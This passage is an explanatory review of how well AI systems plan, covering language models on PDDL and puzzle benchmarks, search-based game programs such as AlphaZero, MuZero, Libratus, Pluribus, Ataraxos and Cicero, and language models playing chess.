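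Results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, and 31 fewer in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well when the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, making one sandwich is much like making the next, so a model that has worked out a routine can apply it to hundreds of children. Sokoban has no such routine, because one careless push can trap a box permanently, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of those tasks.

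Miconic doesn't fit this explanation. A lift can always succeed by fetching its passengers one at a time, so the nine Miconic tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed probably required keeping track of many steps more than making difficult choices. LAMA's plans in this domain are up to 1,438 steps long, but GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

### What obfuscation reveals

For the obfuscated tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to none. DeepSeek R1 fell from 157 to 93, or 41%, and GPT-5's total fell by 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by less than 6%, and it still solved nearly as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Gemini wrote far more reasoning than on the standard tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the loss of meaningful names made the work harder even when it succeeded.

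Renaming doesn't completely hide a domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but it never identified the other four domains. It lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it had been relying on remembered solutions, we would expect a much larger loss in the domains it didn't recognise. A model could still draw on a familiar domain without naming it in its reasoning, but recognition did not appear to make much difference to these scores.

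This is good evidence that the best models don't depend on familiar words to plan, but it doesn't show that they search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required piles from the bottom up. This always works, and in our three-block example it gives the six steps listed in the table. Someone who knows the routine can solve a task with 400 blocks without comparing any alternatives. The validator's result is the same whether a plan came from a remembered routine, a rule worked out on the spot or a search through thousands of states. The model's written reasoning offers some clues about which of these happened, but it may leave out what caused the answer.

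The classical planners also used far less computing power, running on a single processor core and typically needing only seconds. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and requires more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that energy use differs by several orders of magnitude. They tested only satisficing planning, in which any valid plan will do. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

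### Why other benchmarks give worse results

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Sokoban puzzles with nearly everything difficult removed. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The only solution is to move in the same direction the right number of times. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B often solved short corridors, but their accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves and collapsed in the longest corridors.

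The corridors may test counting rather than how far ahead models can plan, which would make these results easier to reconcile with a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Monti and colleagues drew each corridor with text characters and required an exact match with the correct sequence, so one move too many or too few meant failure. A model with a 2% chance of losing count at each square would get through 25 squares about 60% of the time, but through 100 only 13% of the time. Accumulated errors don't explain why GPT-5-mini's accuracy peaked at length 50, which Monti and colleagues suspect was due to memorisation.

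A second experiment also supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini translated the puzzle into PDDL and passed it to a classical planner, which handled all the search. Accuracy improved only modestly. The planner nearly always returned a solution, but the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length, an error that perfect search can't fix. Monti and colleagues suggested "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" in the January preprint, but in the published version they instead emphasise accumulated errors, character counting and state tracking.

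ACPBench Hard, by Kokel and colleagues, tests the separate pieces of reasoning that classical planners perform, rather than the ability to write whole plans. It has 1,040 questions across 13 domains. The best model overall, o1-preview, scored 89% on working out what an action changes and 80% on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer, but only 44% on listing the actions possible in a given state and 12% on naming an action that could never become possible.

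Some of these low scores are partly due to strict marking. A list of possible actions earned a point only if it was complete and contained nothing extra. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%. Asked to find the first impossible step in a faulty plan, o1-preview scored 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position. Strict marking makes sense for a component that a planner will rely on, since one missing action can make the planner miss the only solution, but a system can write a valid plan without listing every possible action.

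The length limit is a bigger problem for judging reasoning models. Kokel and colleagues capped most answers at 1,000 tokens and GPT-oss's at 4,000. DeepSeek R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, on six of the eight question types, probably because R1 reached the limit before finishing. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study could write tens of thousands of tokens.

Huang and colleagues gave the same questions to newer open models, and some of the weakness remained. In one condition, the models ran inside a coding agent and kept files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this explicit search record, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning. The models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

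The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid of sliding tiles with one gap, and every solvable position can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random positions. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% on its first attempt when the prompt included worked examples of a search procedure. This rose to 68% when the model was allowed up to three more attempts, each resuming from the last valid position with a hint about the length of the shortest solution. Under these conditions, a solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

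The researchers then supplied the legal moves and asked for one move at a time, but no model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it reached the limit of 50, but made little progress towards the goal. The list of legal moves had removed much of the need to track the board, so Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly, as well as having an unreliable memory of the board.

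In the one-move condition, however, the model could have looped even if it was planning. It saw the current position and its previous move, but not the other positions it had visited, so it might have worked out a long, valid solution at one prompt, taken the first step, then found a different solution at the next prompt and undone its progress. The loops do show that it wasn't reliably finding short solutions, since a player who always takes the first step of a shortest solution can never loop.

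These studies disagree partly because some tested older models, especially o1-preview, but the same models also did well in one study and badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks but only one of the 50 sliding puzzles before feedback. GPT-5 solved 57% of the competition tasks and at most 30% of the puzzles on a first attempt. Difficulty with state tracking explains the SokoBench results well and at least some of the 8-puzzle failures, many of which were illegal moves. The input format also matters. A PDDL file names each location and states which ones are connected, while a model given a drawn map has to work this out. These explanations don't cover puzzles that require finding a short route among many similar ones. The models' weak results in full-size Sokoban suggest that this remains difficult even when the input is in PDDL.

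### Acting step by step and recognising impossible tasks

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared planning in advance with acting step by step on 50 tasks in ordinary language, each backed by a hidden PDDL model that checked every action. When systems had to submit a complete plan, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. No configuration solved more than 40% when agents acted step by step, even though these agents could inspect the world as they went.

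The step-by-step version is no harder in principle. An agent could read the task, work out a complete plan as before and then carry it out, and the researchers prove that it would do at least as well given enough steps. In practice, the agents changed the world far more often than they checked its state, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. The tests covered four models, including the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so 40% isn't an estimate of what the strongest current agents can do. The result does show that a model that can write a plan may still fail to act on one.

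Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of episodes. A classical planner can report that no plan exists once it has explored every reachable state. Recognising that a task is unsolvable requires reasoning about everything that could happen, not just finding one sequence of actions that works. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with their questions about which states and goals are reachable. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their totals don't measure how well systems recognise unsolvable tasks.

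### Long games in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. Players build a deck before each playthrough and manage their cards over several in-game days, so the game requires planning over a much longer period than a sliding puzzle does. Agents normally get ten playthroughs and take notes as they go, and their score comes from the last two.

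In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and far below an expert's 20 objectives. The agents were particularly bad at avoiding fatigue, which uses up the deck and shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, often because they pursued objectives without first dealing with nearby threats.

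That conclusion was soon out of date. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so this was legitimate play, but it bypassed much of the travel and fatigue management that the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, so they banned the card. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the best human. They have also started to benefit from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

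Progress was similarly fast in Slay the Spire, another card game, and its sequel. Epoch AI found that within months frontier models had gone from barely winning to winning at least 90% of games at the easiest setting, though they won at most 20% at the hardest. These results cover newer models than the PDDL studies, and the games involve chance and longer-term choices. But a game score is weaker evidence of planning than a checked plan, because one discovery can greatly raise the score, as Astra's did.

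### Plans without an opponent

Nothing in a standard PDDL task changes unless the planner acts, so a plan can be a fixed list of actions. The creatures in Earthborne Rangers get in the player's way, but they follow the game's rules and don't try to anticipate what the player will do. With an opponent, a fixed list is no longer enough. Suppose a rival could respond to each of the first five actions in our block example with one of three moves. A complete strategy would have to cover $3^5 = 243$ sequences of replies, and we could prepare much better if we knew which of them the rival was likely to choose. None of the models in these experiments had to predict an opponent's choices.

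## Match results of systems trained on a single game

The strongest board-game programs search through their own moves and their opponent's possible replies, using learned networks to guide the search. Their victories are the best-known evidence that learned systems can plan, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the planning they learned.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go through self-play, starting from random moves and the rules of each game. It uses a single network as both its policy network and its value network.

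Monte Carlo tree search uses the network's outputs to build a tree of continuations from the current position. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move, each with four steps:

1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and follows the most promising move at each step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
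3. Evaluation: the network estimates the position's value and gives a probability for each move from it.
4. Back-up: the program carries the value back along the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move it passed through.

In the selection step, the "most promising" move $a$ in a position $s$ is the one with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

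$Q$ is the average value found so far after the move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of visits. The constant $c$ is about 1.25 in the version that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives in full. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high $P$ but few visits. Here is an invented example after 100 visits, with values from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

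| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.02 |

The next simulation goes to C, which has done well but has been visited only twice. If C keeps doing well, its visit count will climb. If it doesn't, its average and bonus will fall, and the search will go back to the other moves. If the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play A, because in matches it plays the most visited move, and a couple of lucky evaluations can't produce a high visit count.

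The program uses the same formula to choose the opponent's replies, but reverses the values so that the search favours replies that are good for the opponent. In the small game tree from the first section, move A was worth 12 or −4 depending on the reply, and move B was worth 3 or 2. If the search tries each reply to A once, A averages 4 and looks better than B. But the search soon concentrates on the −4 reply. Once that reply has received 98 of 100 visits, A's average is −3.68, and B looks better. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the minimax values.

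In its tree search, AlphaZero therefore treats the opponent as a copy of itself and does not model the particular person or program it is facing.

The search also provides the training signal. After each self-play game, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $z$ is the game's result, $v$ is the value the network predicted, $p_a$ is its probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that the search gave that move. (A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.) The network learns to guess in one pass what the search took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better guesses.

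In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and won 60 of 100 against an earlier DeepMind Go program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was guiding the search very effectively. The 2017 match used Stockfish 8, which evaluated positions with a formula designed by people, whereas today's Stockfish uses a neural network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, since earlier chess and shogi programs depended on techniques specific to each game.

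### Which parts are learned

| Part of the system | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating who is winning | Learned | Learned |
| Suggesting moves to examine | Learned | Learned |
| Working out the position after a move | Hand-written | Learned |
| Recognising legal moves and the end of the game | Hand-written | Mostly learned |
| Selecting lines, averaging values and choosing the final move | Hand-written | Hand-written |

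Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero as AlphaZero's successor. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces new numbers for the position that follows. A third estimates the value of any such position and suggests moves from it. The network is trained to make the numbers useful for predicting results, rewards along the way and the moves a search would favour, so they don't have to describe the pieces or the board.

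During the search, MuZero works entirely with its learned representations and uses the real rules only to check which moves are legal in the current position. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its play kept improving with searches of ten seconds, although its searches in training had taken about a tenth of a second. A flawed model of the game would probably have made its play worse in these longer searches, so MuZero had learned a lot about the consequences of its moves, although people wrote the procedure that compares them.

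To find out what training contributes on its own, we have to remove the hand-written search and look at what remains.

### Chess without the search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network to play without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without generating any of the opponent's possible replies.

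The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network had not simply memorised them.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, some of which played both with and without search. One was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In this table, the versions without search choose moves using only a network's value estimates. When AlphaZero and Leela searched, they used 400 simulations per move.

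| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | not tested | 2,711 |

Search adds 440 points to Leela's rating, enough for an expected score of about 93% against the version without search. A single evaluation can capture most of the skill needed to beat a strong amateur, but explicit search still makes a large difference at the highest level of play.

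The "grandmaster" label also needs qualifying, because the same model's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people, unlike programs, often resign when they are losing, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may be better at punishing occasional tactical mistakes.

The model also had trouble finishing games. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so the network wasn't trained to prefer the faster one. It could start one winning line, switch to another on the next move and drift towards a draw, as we would expect from a system that evaluates moves well but doesn't keep a plan from one move to the next. The researchers fixed this by consulting Stockfish when the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the program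 did use some search in positions it had almost won.

These results don't show whether the network looks ahead internally. Its accuracy improved with depth up to about 16 layers, which might mean that it calculates future moves across its layers, or just that deeper networks evaluate positions better. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network, so a program with no external search can still use information about future moves.

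### Why hidden information breaks this method

AlphaZero's search depends on every position having a value that it can estimate. In games with hidden information, a position may not have a single value. In matching pennies, suppose we have put down heads and covered the coin, and we win if the opponent also shows heads. If we always choose heads, an opponent who knows this will show tails, and our position is worth −1. If we nearly always choose tails, the opponent will show heads, and the same covered coin is worth +1. The value depends on what we would have done in situations that never arose. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, identify this lack of well-defined values as the reason ordinary search fails in these games.

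A tree like AlphaZero's would also wrongly let the simulated opponent reply after seeing our coin. Heads and tails would then both look like certain losses, so nothing would lead the search to mix them evenly, which is the correct strategy.

In poker, whether a bluff works depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a strong hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that a program therefore can't solve the rest of a hand in isolation, the way a chess program can solve the rest of a game.

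The poker program Libratus first computed a rough strategy, called the blueprint, for the whole of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, using a simplified version of the game. During a hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) explains the condition this new strategy had to meet. Whatever cards the opponent holds, the strategy must not give them a reason to steer the game into that part. A new strategy that meets this condition can't be more exploitable than the blueprint. When a professional bet an amount that the simplified game did not include, Libratus could solve the situation again with the actual bet.

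In 2017, Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It updated itself overnight, using the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in the blueprint to fill with further approximations to an equilibrium strategy. It did not try to exploit their individual habits.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six players with Pluribus. Searching to the end of a hand would have taken too long, so Pluribus stopped early, at positions for which it had no reliable values. To compensate, it let each player in the search choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand.

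Matching pennies shows why this helps. If a search assumes the opponent will toss a fair coin, always showing heads looks as good as mixing, and the program might settle on it. If the imagined opponent can choose between always showing heads and always showing tails, only an even mix is safe. In Pluribus, the choices were the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. The search therefore represents several ways an opponent could play, but it doesn't estimate which of them the person at the table prefers.

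Pluribus played 10,000 hands against a pool of 13 professionals, five at a time. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that it won 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per hand, or $480 per hundred hands with a $100 big blind. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in a second test, two leading professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each lost to five copies of Pluribus over 5,000 hands. These results are the main evidence that Pluribus's strategy is sound, because an equilibrium strategy is not guaranteed to avoid losses against several opponents.

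### Two Stratego programs

The poker methods track every hand that a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of these. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that some games have far too many hidden possibilities for this. One is Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights.

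DeepMind's DeepNash played Stratego without search or an explicit model of the opponent's hidden pieces (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*). It learned a policy through self-play, with a training method that pushed the policy towards an equilibrium strategy.

In one game, DeepNash bluffed by chasing a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces on the board. The human player apparently took the Scout for DeepNash's highest-ranking piece, tried to ambush it with a Spy and lost the Spy. DeepNash may have been thinking about its opponent's beliefs, as a person playing this way would, or it may have learned only that chases like this tend to win games. The game record isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

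DeepNash won 84% of its games on the Gravon website and reached the site's all-time top three. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) argue that these results overstate its strength. By 2022 most strong players had left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

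Sokota and colleagues built a different kind of Stratego program, Ataraxos. It also learns a policy through self-play, but it then trains a belief network on the resulting games to estimate the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program uses the belief network to sample complete boards consistent with its observations. It plays each candidate move on these boards and continues for up to 40 moves, with its policy network choosing for both sides. A value network scores the final positions, and the average score for each candidate is its estimated value $q(a)$.

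Ataraxos then adjusts its policy instead of simply playing the move with the highest estimate. Apart from a much smaller adjustment towards random play, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{network}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\alpha}.$$

Moves with higher estimates become more likely, but a large $\alpha$ keeps the new probabilities close to the original policy. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, which keeps it unpredictable.

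In a 20-game series, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The series ran over three weeks to give him time to prepare. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

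The appendix compares several versions of the program. Some of the Elo gaps between them are large, even though Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego, where random play can shrink the differences between players.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search, as used against Niemeijer | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 2,148 |
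| Search with nothing to keep it close to the network's policy | 1,733 |

Search adds 123 points, much less than in chess. The trained beliefs seem to account for a good part of this gain, although the uncertainty ranges for the second and third rows overlap slightly. The policy is also strong without search. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to learn its style.

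Every simulated game assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, and the belief network's estimates of the hidden pieces rest on the same assumption. When the search relies entirely on these simulations (last row of the table), it finds moves that exploit quirks of Ataraxos's own policy but fail against anyone else, and the program is 362 points weaker than it would be without search. Keeping close to the original policy limits the damage from a wrong prediction, much as minimax caution does. The assumption is harmless in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, because Ataraxos's partners there were copies of itself, and its scores rose as more of the players searched.

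Search has also worked in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which beat the best earlier program and human players, including the world's best. As in Stratego, a good player has to consider what the opponent knows. Obscuro's search is designed to do this without listing every possibility consistent with the two players' shared knowledge.

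### Does a program need search to win?

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Players can see only the cells they own and those next to them. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and army size, but not where the army is. Both players move every half second.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a small transformer to play Generals.io against its current self, with a reward based only on winning or losing. The program has no search or separate belief network. It picks each action in a single pass, using the current view and some hand-designed memory, such as the last seen positions of enemy units and changes in the opponent's totals.

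After a week of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, by 32 to 18. Both players knew they were playing a bot, according to Straka's own account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. The agent also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial, but it had slipped to second on the ladder by the time Straka wrote the account, as other people had started building on the published code.

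The new agent won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, an older bot with about thirty hand-written plans, several planning algorithms and an explicit system for tracking enemy armies through the fog. Explicit planning and opponent tracking are therefore not enough to beat a good learned policy, at least in this game.

A program can beat the best people at a long game with hidden information without hand-written search. But half-second turns leave people very little time to think, which favours fast and accurate reactions. Straka and colleagues didn't test a version of their agent with search, so we don't know how much search would strengthen it. Search helps a lot in chess, where a program has more time and one missed reply can lose the game.

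The agent may have learned some of what other programs have built in. Straka and colleagues found one attention head in the network, a component that picks out relevant parts of the input, that seems to follow the hidden general. After the players had met but before the general was visible, the head's attention peaked on the correct three-by-three patch 32% of the time and within one patch of it 79% of the time. Random guesses would score 1.6% and 12%. The researchers did not test whether altering the head changed the agent's play, so its role in choosing moves is unknown. The finding also concerns where the opponent's general is, not what the opponent will do next.

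### Cicero, which predicts the other players

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War, in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players have to form alliances, so a strategy that works well against copies of a program can fail with people. The copies may share conventions that a human ally doesn't know.

Meta's Diplomacy team built Cicero for this game and described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero starts with a model trained on human games, which predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It then refines these predictions on the assumption that players have habits but also want to do well. For each player, the refined probability of an action has the form

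$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is how likely a person would be to choose the action, $u(a)$ is its expected value given what everyone else seems likely to do, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight habit has. Cicero chooses its own action in response to these predictions, and a language model writes messages to match the plan.

This has the same form as Ataraxos's update, except that Ataraxos starts from its own policy and Cicero starts from predictions of human behaviour. Those predictions also depend on the current conversation. If France tells Cicero that it will support an attack on Belgium, Cicero's forecast of France's moves can change. Of the systems here, Cicero comes closest to modelling the particular players it faces.

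Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero's success came largely from strategy rather than communication. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, and found that it consistently outplayed the human players but was poor at persuasion and deception.

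Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier found similar results with a related program, Diplodocus, in a version of Diplomacy without messages. Over 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the program had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. "Strategy" in these programs includes a forecast of how people tend to move, so the finding about communication doesn't show that prediction was unimportant. To measure how much prediction contributed, researchers would have to change only the forecasts, and Cicero's league record doesn't include that comparison.

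### What a win can tell us

Winning against strong opponents is good evidence that a program handles the replies they are likely to make. Such players punish simple errors, and Niemeijer had weeks to find a pattern in Ataraxos's play. But 20 games can't expose every weakness, and earlier attacks on superhuman Go programs showed that very strong systems can have serious ones.

The results are much weaker evidence that a program understands its particular opponent. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent can react to what an opponent does during a game, but they carry nothing over to the next one. If two people made the same moves, each program would treat them identically, even if one had bluffed in every previous game and the other never had. A human expert would use that history. Ataraxos had no information about who its opponents were, although players who faced it said that they always seemed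 to do what it wanted.

A score also doesn't show that a program has learned the principles that make its moves good. AlphaZero rediscovered the most popular human chess openings through self-play, but its training method works poorly on Nim, a matchstick game with a simple winning formula.

We can learn more about a program's planning by comparing its play with and without search than by looking at its victories. None of these matches included a similar test for opponent prediction. Such a test would have the program play two equally strong opponents with opposite habits, such as one who bluffs too often and one who bluffs too rarely, and check whether it learns to treat them differently.

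## Language models playing chess, poker and bluffing games

AlphaZero, Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were each trained on the game they played. A general language model learns mostly from text, so its skill at chess or poker has to come from reading about the game or from some broader ability. Tournaments give conflicting impressions of how well these models play. Many of the models researchers tested in 2025 couldn't beat a chess opponent that moved at random, but by late 2026 newer ones were running successful conspiracies in a bluffing game.

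### Chess against a random opponent

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 language models in 30 games each against a program that picks moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for a drawing of the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It saw no record of earlier moves. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid answer or went through ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw.

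| Model | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Lost by failing to give a valid move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |
| o3 (medium effort) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 3.3% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

The averages leave out more than ten models that scored nothing at all.

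The random player never checkmated a reasoning model. These models lost only by breaking the rules of the game or of the conversation, which is how DeepSeek R1 lost most of its games. GPT-4o never lost through an invalid answer, so formatting doesn't explain why it checkmated the random player in only one of 30 games. Its games lasted an average of 97 moves by each side, so most of them must have run to the move limit or close to it.

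Some of the aimlessness could be due to the missing move history, as with the sliding puzzles that models had to solve one move at a time. When Kolasani and colleagues gave two reasoning models the previous moves, Grok 3 Mini's score (wins plus half of draws) rose from 62% to 75%, and o4-mini's rose from 73% to 77%. Each setting had only 30 games, so these gains could be due to chance.

The researchers also used Stockfish to grade the moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11% at low effort and 4% at medium effort. These rates exclude illegal moves, because only moves played on the board were graded. Extra computing time improved the moves, as we would expect from a system that plans, but it could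 also have helped the model keep track of where the pieces were.

Changing the format made a large difference. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73% in the standard set-up and 97% when the researchers put the board and the legal moves into the prompt, so that it only had to name a move. Replacing the drawn board in the standard set-up with FEN, a standard one-line code for a chess position, raised the score to 95%. The game and the opponent were the same each time, so much of the original shortfall came from using the tools and reading the drawing. Grok 3 Mini gained much less from these changes, and its score fell to 37% when it could no longer ask for the legal moves.

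### Chess against engines

Beating a random player is a very low bar, so Kolasani and colleagues moved the best models on to Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They treated the engine's rating at each level as fixed and found the rating that best explained each model's results. On the Elo scale, a player rated $R_A$ has an expected score against a player rated $R_B$ of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

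The strongest model, o3 at low effort, was rated 758. A player with that rating should score about 95% against the engine's weakest level, rated 250, and about 3% against the level rated 1,375. The scale roughly matches that of Chess.com, where 758 is slightly above average and far below master level.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), published in July, two months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports no better results. Thirteen models played over 800 games under four sets of conditions. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and some lost to random play. With extra chess training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, came close to much larger reasoning models, so some of the larger models' weakness may be due to lack of practice.

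### Puzzles that no model has seen

A full game tests several skills at once, and one mistake in keeping track of it can end the game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on one move in each of 100 positions. To create the positions, a program played six random moves for each side, and Stockfish then continued at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish searched the finished games for positions where one move was clearly best and the player had missed it. The program discarded positions where the best move was an obvious capture. Because the openings are random, a model is very unlikely to have seen any of these positions before.

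Each model gets the position in FEN and up to a million tokens to work with. It must give the starting and ending squares of the best move and gets no partial credit.

Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, without an engine.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
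| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

These scores are rough because each person attempted so few puzzles. Someone who gets 15 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true success rate from 53% to 89%. The sample was also slightly harder than the full set, since AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on it.

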